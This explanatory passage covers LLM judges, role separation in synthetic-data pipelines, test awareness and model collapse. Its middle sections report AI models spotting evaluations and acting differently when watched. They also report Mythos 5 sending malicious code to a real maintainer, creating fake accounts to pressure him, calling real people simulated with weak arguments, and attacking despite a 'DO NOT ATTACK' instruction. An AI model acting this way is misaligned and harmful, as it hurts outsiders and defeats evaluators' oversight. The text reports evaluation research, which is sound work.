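Suppose the reference steps for a refund are to look up the order, read the policy and issue the refund. The agent reads the policy before looking up the order but is otherwise correct. The program gives it 1 for tools, inputs and coverage, but 1/3 for step order, because only the refund is in its expected place. A judge that gives full marks on all four criteria has an agreement of 1 on the first three and 1/3 on the fourth, an average of 83%. The judge may be right, since the agent can do the first two steps in either sequence.

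The table shows average agreement on the hard tasks, with equal weight for each of the five models that attempted them.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 78.7% |

Without the reference, the judges are less than 2 points apart, although the largest are far more capable than the smallest. Agreement depends much more on which model made the calls, averaging 84.3% for Llama-3.3-70B and 70.6% for SmolLM3-3B, a small model that makes more mistakes.

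The scoring method helps explain this pattern. If a judge always gives full marks, its agreement equals the program's score p, because 1 − |p − 1| = p. Such a judge would look accurate on a good agent and poor on a bad one without detecting any errors. The prompt for judging without a reference pushed judges towards this behaviour by instructing them to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, agreement rose by 5.6 points for the small model's calls but by no more than 1 point for those of the three strongest models. They conclude that task difficulty is the main limit when the agent is capable.

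Adding more judges did not help. On hard tasks without a reference, a panel of all six reached 79.5%, slightly below the best single judge. The judges evidently made many of the same mistakes, so averaging could not remove them. Letting a judge reason at length changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points. Scoring each criterion separately, instead of giving a free-form assessment, raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent but slightly lowered it on hard tasks for another.

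A reference can also mislead a judge. Across all difficulty levels, providing one lowered GPT-5.4's agreement by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. These judges tended to penalise workable sequences that differed from the reference. Verma and colleagues then gave judges a reference from an unrelated task. On one set of hard tasks, Gemini's agreement was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference and 84.6% with none. The presence of a reference, rather than its content, seems to have lowered Gemini's agreement. QwQ-32B scored almost the same with the wrong reference as with none, so it apparently ignored the reference that did not fit the task.

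The program is itself an imperfect standard. On 120 hard records, it agreed with a human annotator 92.7% of the time overall but only 82.5% on inputs. The disagreements about inputs often arose because the program penalised extra inputs that the annotator accepted. GPT-OSS-120B was the best judge when measured against the annotator instead of the program. A developer choosing a judge should therefore compare its scores with human scores on a sample of the actual task.

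### Separating the roles

These biases become more serious when one model family writes the training data, writes the test and scores the answers. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but a model tends to count from the date of the order. If it writes the training conversations, the student model learns to refuse some customers who are entitled to a refund. If it also writes the test, the reference answers contain the same mistake. If it then judges the answers, it gives the student full marks for refusing those customers.

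Such a test measures how closely the student matches its teacher. A high score could mean that the student is good, that it shares the teacher's errors, or that it writes in a style the teacher scores highly, and the results can't be used to tell which. Training on the low-scoring answers would make the problem worse, because it would teach the student to repeat the teacher's mistakes where it had avoided them.

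If a model from another family fills one of the roles, the mistake may show up as a disagreement. Anthropic did this in its first Petri study, using five models from three companies as both auditors and judges and averaging over all 25 combinations. But AgentJudgeBench's panel suggests that models from different companies can still miss the same errors. A calculation from the delivery date, or a staff member's review of some of the refusals, would be a stronger check because it adds information that none of the models supplied.

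The test also needs to differ in content from the training data. In Anthropic's experiments, described earlier, training on scenarios that resembled the test lowered misconduct on the test but not on a broader audit. Having a different author write the test would not have prevented this if the scenarios were still nearly the same.

### When a model suspects a test

Many generated scenarios contain clues that they are artificial. In one Petri transcript, the messages were dated 2024, although the training data of some tested models included later events. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the test would then make it look safer than it is.

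Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues that a model is being tested that come from the task itself from those that come from poor simulation. A test of whether a model will misuse sensitive files has to offer it sensitive files, even if that looks suspicious, but implausible users and contradictory tool results are avoidable. Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and flags any that seem unrealistic for rewriting. Researchers also revised the seed instructions to give more background and to place opportunities for misconduct later and less obviously in the conversation.

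On Claude models, the two changes together reduced how often models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most models. However, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed the subtler opportunities. A lower score on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model didn't notice an opportunity to act.

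Another approach is to simulate less. Dish, an addition to Petri, places the target inside a real coding agent. The target receives the same instructions and tool definitions as in normal use, which leaves fewer details for the auditor to invent. Dish comes from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had earlier built its own tool on top of Petri to simulate realistic deployments when it tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research.

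Models still often show awareness that they may be being tested, and counting only the times they say so openly gives a minimum for how often this happens. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 also shows significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always express it.

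An incident in July 2026 allowed a rare comparison between simulated and real situations. During an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then generated 100 similar scenarios and ran eight models through them in Petri. Each model had a legitimate target to attack and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

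| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
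| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly about the difficulty of carrying out an attack, so it might attack more often where attacks are easier.

The newer Claude models seem much safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer Claude models gave that answer much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Claude Opus 5 was the auditor in every run and also one of the models under test.

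A model may behave unusually well if it suspects an alignment test, but unusually badly if it believes its surroundings are fake and nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate could therefore overstate how often it would attack if real people could be hurt, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

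Yet Mythos 5 had also described the real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how far evidence could change its behaviour by editing the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

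The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers who use coding assistants keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because it may say the same about real ones.

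## How repeated training on generated data causes model collapse

Most of the loops described so far receive some outside information, such as source documents, test results or a teacher's answers. Model collapse can occur when a loop receives none. One model generates a dataset, a second model trains on it and generates another, and so on for many rounds. Each dataset is a finite sample of what the previous model could have generated, so it leaves something out, and later models cannot recover it. Two small examples that don't involve neural networks show how these losses add up.

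### How a word disappears

Suppose a model is just a table of word frequencies. Training means counting the words in a dataset, and generating means drawing words at random according to the table. The word "goodwill" has a probability of 0.001, and each round's dataset contains 1,000 words. A single draw misses "goodwill" with probability 0.999, so the chance that all 1,000 draws miss it is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

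If "goodwill" doesn't appear in the sample, the new table gives it a probability of 0, and it can never return. If it does appear, its probability usually changes. Three appearances, for example, would raise it to 0.003 for the next round. The average over many runs stays at 0.001 because the few runs in which the word becomes common offset the many in which it disappears. Every run eventually produces only one word, and the chance that this word is "goodwill" is 0.001.

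Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long words last when every dataset is the same size. If a rare word appears λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving k rounds is about 1 − exp(−λg), where g is 1 for the first round and each later g is 1 − exp(−previous g). The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Appearances in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
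|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A larger dataset makes a word less likely to be lost only if it contains the word more times, and even an enormous dataset contains names and facts that appear only once. Unlike the table, a neural language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so it can occasionally produce a word that was missing from its training data. But it has had no examples from which to learn how to use that word.

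### How a bell curve narrows

A Gaussian, or bell curve, has two adjustable numbers: its mean (the centre) and its variance (the spread). Suppose that in each round a program draws 100 numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses the results as the next curve. Suresh and colleagues write the change in variance as

new variance = old variance × χ²/99

where χ² is the sum of the squares of 99 random draws from a standard bell curve. This sum averages 99, so the multiplier averages 1 and the estimate is correct on average. In a typical round, however, the multiplier is about 14% too high or too low. A 14% rise and a 14% fall do not cancel out, because 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98. After 50 such pairs, or 100 rounds, the variance is 0.98^50 of its original value, or about 36%. After 1,000 rounds a typical run has only about 0.004% left.

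The average variance over many runs nevertheless stays at its original value. After 100 rounds, roughly a quarter of runs have a larger variance than they started with, some much larger, and these offset the many runs whose variance has shrunk.

The mean drifts too. The average of n draws misses the current mean by a random amount, and the expected square of this error is the current variance divided by n. The errors in different rounds are equally likely to go in either direction, so their expected squares add up. Because the expected variance stays constant, the expected squared error after t rounds is

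t × variance/n

With 100 draws per round, this expected error equals the original variance after 100 rounds and 10 times that after 1,000. In any single run, though, the mean moves in smaller steps as the curve narrows, and Suresh and colleagues prove that it eventually settles, usually at the wrong value. The expected error keeps growing only because of the rare runs in which the curve stays wide.

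This process is slow when the samples are large. With n draws per round, the variance takes about n rounds to fall to 37% of its original value, so with a million draws it would take about a million rounds. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that increasing the sample size each round can keep the drift of the mean bounded. In their example, the variance is fixed at 1 and the original dataset has n numbers. If each synthetic dataset is twice as large as the one before, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds 2/n, compared with 1/n from the real data alone. The extra synthetic data adds no information about the original distribution, but it preserves the previous model's estimate more accurately.

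### The study that made the term famous

The term "model collapse" comes from *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), which adapted it from mode collapse in GANs. It became widely known after a revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature*. The revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events (the "tails" of the distribution). In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

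They attribute collapse to three kinds of error:

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples, as in both examples above. They consider it the main cause.
- **Functional expressivity error** occurs when a model cannot represent its data. A single bell curve, for instance, cannot fit data with two peaks. Without the other errors, this would cause damage only in the first round, since every later model could copy its predecessor exactly.
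- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Their main theorem extends the Gaussian example to any number of dimensions. It measures error by the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two one-dimensional bell curves is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

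Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the sample size stays fixed, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. This holds even if the original data is not Gaussian.

To test language models, the researchers used Meta's OPT-125m, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this generated text and repeated the process. When they kept no original data for training, perplexity on real articles worsened from 20 to 28. When they added a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly. Even the worse result was far below the 115 that OPT-125m scored before any fine-tuning, so the models were still learning something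 useful from generated text.

Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

The experiment does not isolate sampling error, because the models generated text with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations and discards unusual ones whatever the dataset's size. But every block began with real text, which probably limited the damage. The 2023 version of the paper described these results more cautiously, reporting only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models.

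### The same problem in images

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) found a similar decline in image models trained from scratch in every round. (MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease.) The paper measured quality by how realistic the generated images were, and diversity by how much of the range of real images they covered.

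When models trained only on earlier models' images, both measures fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in generated faces became stronger with each generation, and a model that generated handwritten digits was producing illegible ones by the tenth. Developers often set image models to favour typical, high-quality outputs. In these experiments, doing so kept the images realistic but made diversity fall faster. In the Gaussian example, drawing numbers closer to the mean similarly makes the curve narrow sooner and leaves the mean less time to drift.

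Keeping a fixed set of real images slowed the decline but did not prevent it, whereas enough new real images in every round did.

### When the software causes the repetition

In some experiments, language models' output shrank to a few phrases within a handful of rounds, much faster than expected from the arithmetic. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one such case to how vLLM, a popular program, generates random numbers.

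For each position in a text, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A developer can set a seed, which makes the draws repeatable. If a batch of prompts shares one seed, every prompt gets the same draws at the same position, so vLLM can pick a token with a very small draw in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next round uses the same seed, the token's ratio exceeds the others by a larger margin, and the effect builds up.

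Liu and Han had each model continue 4,200 Wikipedia openings per round, then fine-tuned a new copy of the original model on 2,100 of the continuations. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three rounds. This share was at least 98% at the start in every case.

| Same draws for every prompt | Same draws in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
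| Yes | Yes | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Yes | No | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The rapid loss of variety occurred only when prompts shared the same random draws and each round reused them. The arithmetic assumes new random errors in each round, which partly cancel out, whereas a reused seed produces errors in the same direction every time. By the third round, one phrase appeared in every text from the smaller model. Giving each prompt its own seed restored much of the variety, but the phrase still opened 46% of the texts, so training had changed the model's weights to favor it.

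With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested changed only slowly, but three became incoherent within three rounds. One of the three ended up producing strings of brackets and punctuation. Nearly all its four-word sequences were unique, so high variety does not guarantee quality.

Most of these results come from a single run per setting, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published study of collapse, but they did not establish how much it affected that study's results. The seeding pattern probably cannot explain the OPT-125m results, because beam search normally uses no random draws.

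### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether collapse is a serious threat partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In the table, "error" means average error on real data.

| Definition of collapse | Results above that meet it |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | None clearly, since researchers rarely say how large a rise counts |
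| Error rises at all | OPT-125m, and the image models without enough new real data |
| Error grows without limit | The expected error of the Gaussian |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | The Gaussian's variance, the word table in the long run, and the StableLM models with a reused seed |
| More data improves models by less than the usual scaling trend predicts | None, because these experiments did not test it |
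| Distinct kinds of output vanish or blend together | The digit images, and the word table in the long run |
| Rare outputs vanish | The word table |
| Outputs appear that do not belong to the real data | OPT-125m, the cross-hatched faces, and the three incoherent models |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained face-image models on a fixed set of real photographs and a growing pool of synthetic ones. The distance between generated and real images roughly doubled by the fifth round, then levelled off. They treated this as degradation. A team led by Matthias Gerstgrasser took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because they counted only error that grows without limit as collapse.

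Schaeffer and colleagues find the same problem within the work of Shumailov and colleagues. The 2023 version defines collapse as first losing rare events and later blending distinct kinds of data, but its Gaussian theorem is about error that grows without limit. In the Wasserstein formula, the expected contribution from the standard deviations cannot exceed twice the original variance. The contribution from the means grows without limit, so the theorem's unlimited error comes from the drifting mean, not from vanishing tails. Within a run, narrowing even slows the drift, since a curve that has narrowed almost to a point hardly moves.

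The OPT-125m result is also milder than the word "collapse" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues note that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They accept that the strange new outputs meet one definition of model collapse, but argue that the results do not show error growing without limit, different kinds of data blending together or the tails of the distribution disappearing.

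There is still confusion about what "model collapse" means. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines it broadly as declining performance when models train on more and more synthetic data.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse is too slow to matter. In the word-table example, the expected number of rounds before only one word remains grows in proportion to the dataset's size. They estimate that, with the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. However, a word that appears once in all that text still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. They expect some rare data to be lost in practice but consider it unclear how much.

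### A test on larger models

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models also get worse when they train on their own text. They used versions of OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote one billion tokens, starting each text from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. It then continued its pretraining on those one billion tokens. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

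| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, empty | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, empty | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

Some differences are small enough to be chance, but the average fell in every round and every setting. The larger model lost at least as much as the smaller one. Perplexity on the original training data was also higher after three rounds in all six settings, although the 13B model's briefly improved, from 9.61 to 9.32, after its first round with empty prompts. These results count as collapse if the term means any rise in error. Three rounds are too few to show whether the error would keep growing. The decline was gradual, perhaps because each model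 kept the weights it had learned earlier from trillions of tokens.

Further training can damage a model even when the text is good, so Nakamura and colleagues also trained both models for one round on a billion tokens from a carefully selected corpus. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6, and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3. The generated text was therefore the more likely cause of the decline.

Filtering did not produce a gain either. In a one-round test, the 7B model generated three times as much text as needed, and the researchers kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5. The middle third preserved the original score, but one round is too few to tell whether that would last. Unlike a verifier, a perplexity filter adds no information about whether the text is correct.

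Nakamura and colleagues found that the generated texts became more similar in meaning over the rounds. This loss of variety did not explain the decline, because the 7B model's texts were least varied after three rounds with 64-token prompts, the setting in which it kept its highest score. Their similarity measure averages over whole texts, so it could easily miss the loss of rare words or facts.

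Nakamura and colleagues think poor quality is a more likely cause. GPT-4o compared texts the 7B model generated from empty prompts with text from the original corpus, and chose the original 86% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second. The researchers conclude that the gains other teams report when models train on their own output probably come from information that people build into the process, such as carefully designed prompts and quality checks. They did not test such a process.

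## Real data, mixing and filtering as protection against collapse

The clearest cases of collapse come from experiments where each model trains only on the previous model's output. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original data, filtering generated data with a verifier, or mixing generated text with real text. These protections add outside information at different points and fail in different ways.

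### Keeping the old data

When a model generates a new dataset, a developer can replace the old data with it or add it to everything collected so far. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. They had each model generate a dataset of the same size, then trained a new model from scratch. Over the rounds, the error on held-out stories rose when the generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones.

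The extra data does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers made the synthetic datasets just as large but left out the original stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed source that the loop could not alter, and that source did not need to be written by people.

A simple regression shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose a model learns the relationship between some inputs and an output from noisy real examples, and its expected squared error is c. The next round's examples pair the same inputs with the model's predictions plus new random noise. If these examples replace the old ones, the next model keeps the previous model's error and adds a new one of the same expected size. After n rounds, the expected squared error is n × c.

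If the examples accumulate, the new dataset makes up only 1/n of the data in round n. The older data, fitted by itself, would give the previous estimate again, so

new estimate = previous estimate + (new random error)/n

The expected square of that last term is c/n². Adding up the rounds gives

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

The sum has a limit because each round disturbs the estimate much less than the one before. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' set-up, c is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of inputs. They also consider a compromise in which the data is entirely synthetic but the dataset in round n is n times the original size. The sum then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, without the squares, and grows slowly without limit. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of c.

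| Round | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, so the protection does not require a constant share of real data. But the protection only limits the damage. A model trained on the real examples alone would have an error of c, so the synthetic data never helps in this setting.

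A model's outputs can also lose detail while its average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly over the rounds even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Accumulation also makes each round of training larger and more expensive. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a third workflow, in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a subset of fixed size. They compared it with replacement and full accumulation using bell curves, another statistical method for estimating distributions, and fine-tuned language models. Replacement led to collapse in every case, and full accumulation kept the models stable. With fixed-size subsets, performance declined slowly.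 Kazdan and colleagues suggest that this workflow may be the most realistic of the three, and note that nobody has proved how it behaves in the long run.

Even full accumulation can fail. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood estimation, which, like next-token training, aims to find the model that makes the training data most probable. They proved that accumulation prevents collapse if small changes in a model's parameters cause only small changes in its output and each round has enough examples. This holds even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of examples needed grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

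They then constructed cases that break the smoothness condition. In one, the real data consists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly, but it gives numbers between 2 and 3 a probability of about 1/(4n), where n is the number of real examples. When the model generates n numbers, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one falls in that range, however large n is. The family of models includes a very narrow spike that can be centered on such a number, making it extremely probable. The second model uses the spike, so its output is far from the real data even though the training set still contains all the real examples.

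Barzilai and Shamir describe these constructions as artificial. They argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, and that collapse this fast is unlikely without such abrupt behaviour. The result still rules out a general guarantee that keeping the real data is enough.

### Filtering with a verifier

Filtering can improve a model as well as limit the damage, because a verifier can supply information that the generator lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a verifier accepts or rejects each generated example, and the next model trains on the accepted ones. The verifier may be a person or a better model, and may make mistakes.

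Suppose the true average time for a refund is 10 days. A model trained on only a few records estimates 13 days and generates times around that average with a standard deviation of one day. The verifier uses an estimate of 10.5 days and rejects any time more than two days from it. In the first round, it rejects every time above 12.5 days, about 69% of the data, and the accepted times average about 11.9. A new model trained on those times generates times around 11.9, and the accepted ones average about 11.4. The accepted times average about 11.2 in the third round and 11.0 in the fourth.

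The estimate improves quickly at first, then approaches the verifier's own estimate of 10.5. If the first model had estimated 9 days, its successors' estimates would have improved until they reached 10 and then got worse. A stricter verifier would move the estimate towards 10.5 faster without changing where it ends up.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for regression. After one round of filtering, the expected squared error has three parts:

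error = noise from the new sample + what remains of the first model's random error + (bias from the verifier)²

Accepting more examples reduces the first part, and filtering reduces the second. The third is the bias added by an imperfect verifier. One round therefore helps if it reduces random error by more than it adds bias. Over many rounds, if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model's estimate converges on the verifier's. Even a perfect verifier needs several rounds, because the accepted examples still partly reflect the old model's mistake.

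The researchers also tested this on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then repeated a cycle of generation and training for 40 rounds. In each round, a discriminator scored the generated images for realism, and the next generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). The best score was 21.17, close to the 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images degraded severely.

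The strongest discriminator was trained on all 60,000 real images, and its choices gave the generator information from that larger collection. A developer with the same images could have trained the generator on them directly and got a better result. Filtering is more useful when a good verifier is available but its training data is not. With discriminators trained on fewer real images, the improvement stopped early or reversed. The discriminator also rejected unusual digits more often because they were harder to generate well, which limited variety.

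Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. A language model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles, and a program kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Performance rose over the first several of 15 rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without filtering stayed near its starting point. The program had access to the correct answers, so the experiment tests filtering under unusually good conditions.

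Even a verifier with access to the true values can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression in which the verifier accepts an answer only if it is within δ of the true value. The paper compares full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's parameters, with partial fine-tuning, which freezes some to save computation.

In full fine-tuning, a stricter check (a smaller δ) can greatly reduce error. If the generator's answers are varied enough and plenty still pass, the fraction of the old squared error that remains is roughly proportional to δ⁴, so halving δ reduces it by a factor of about 16. But halving δ also roughly halves the number of accepted answers. In partial fine-tuning, the frozen parameters cause extra errors that only a large sample can average out, so tightening the check improves the model at first but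 eventually makes it worse.

Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the generator's answers can help. If the generator always answers 13 when the truth is 10, and the verifier accepts only answers from 9 to 11, nothing passes. With some randomness, the generator occasionally answers 10 or 11 and can learn from them. With too much randomness, so few answers pass that the next estimate becomes unreliable. The temperature setting similarly controls randomness in a language model's answers.

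Any filter repeats its verifier's mistakes. Meta-verification, described earlier, can catch invented objections but not errors that both models miss. Teams can reduce the problem by checking a sample of both accepted and rejected examples against an outside source, because the accepted ones alone cannot show what the filter wrongly removed.

### Selecting what people prefer

A filter can also select for what people prefer instead of what is correct. Yi and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Ferbach and colleagues in which people choose among a model's outputs and the next model trains on their choices. Successive models produce more of the outputs with the highest reward, which are the ones people like best. Eventually they produce nothing else, so average reward reaches its maximum but diversity collapses.

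This can happen even when people's preferences are weak. Suppose a model begins half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and customers who see both prefer "Hi" 60% of the time. In each round, the developer generates pairs of replies and trains the next model on the preferred one from each pair. If p is the current share of "Hi", the next share is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both replies begin with "Hi", and the second covers mixed pairs. The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round and 89% after ten, and continues towards 100%. The model ends up with a single greeting even though customers' choices were split 60 to 40. A correctness check that accepts both greetings would not push the model towards either one, although chance could still change the balance.

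Stopping after a few rounds would preserve some variety. Adding real replies in every round would too, because they would keep bringing "Hello" back. Neither change would make the model reproduce the 60–40 split, because choosing the preferred reply rewards the more popular option every time, not in proportion to its popularity.

### Mixing rephrased text into pretraining

Pretraining on synthetic text usually involves a single round of generation by a model other than the one being trained. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers at Meta tested which mixture of real and synthetic text works best. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages, either as polished articles or as questions and answers, and by writing textbook chapters from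 keywords found on the web.

When the data budget was large, training on a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text, especially with small budgets, and so was a mixture of two thirds textbooks and one third web text. The researchers say the textbook results are consistent with the patterns predicted by work on model collapse. However, a mixture with only one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

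The best share of polished rephrasings was about 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% towards 30% as the models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, and its word frequencies were further from those of the test documents. Mixtures still performed better, so the benefits of cleaner writing apparently outweighed the narrower vocabulary.

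The comparison somewhat favours synthetic data because the web text was unfiltered. Rephrasing removes clutter as well as changing the style, so a developer who had already filtered the pages might gain less from it. The study also measured loss instead of performance on tasks, and projected that synthetic data would be less useful for larger models.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and its partners addressed some of these gaps in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They rephrased web pages into structured formats. For each comparison, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The model trained on the strongest existing web dataset scored 13.77.

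| Format | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The web text in these mixtures scored only 11.82 by itself, so for all four formats the mixture scored higher than either the web text or the rephrased text alone. Rephrased text improved factual knowledge and reading comprehension, while web text preserved performance on everyday reasoning. The researchers caution that structured formats may help partly because they resemble the benchmarks.

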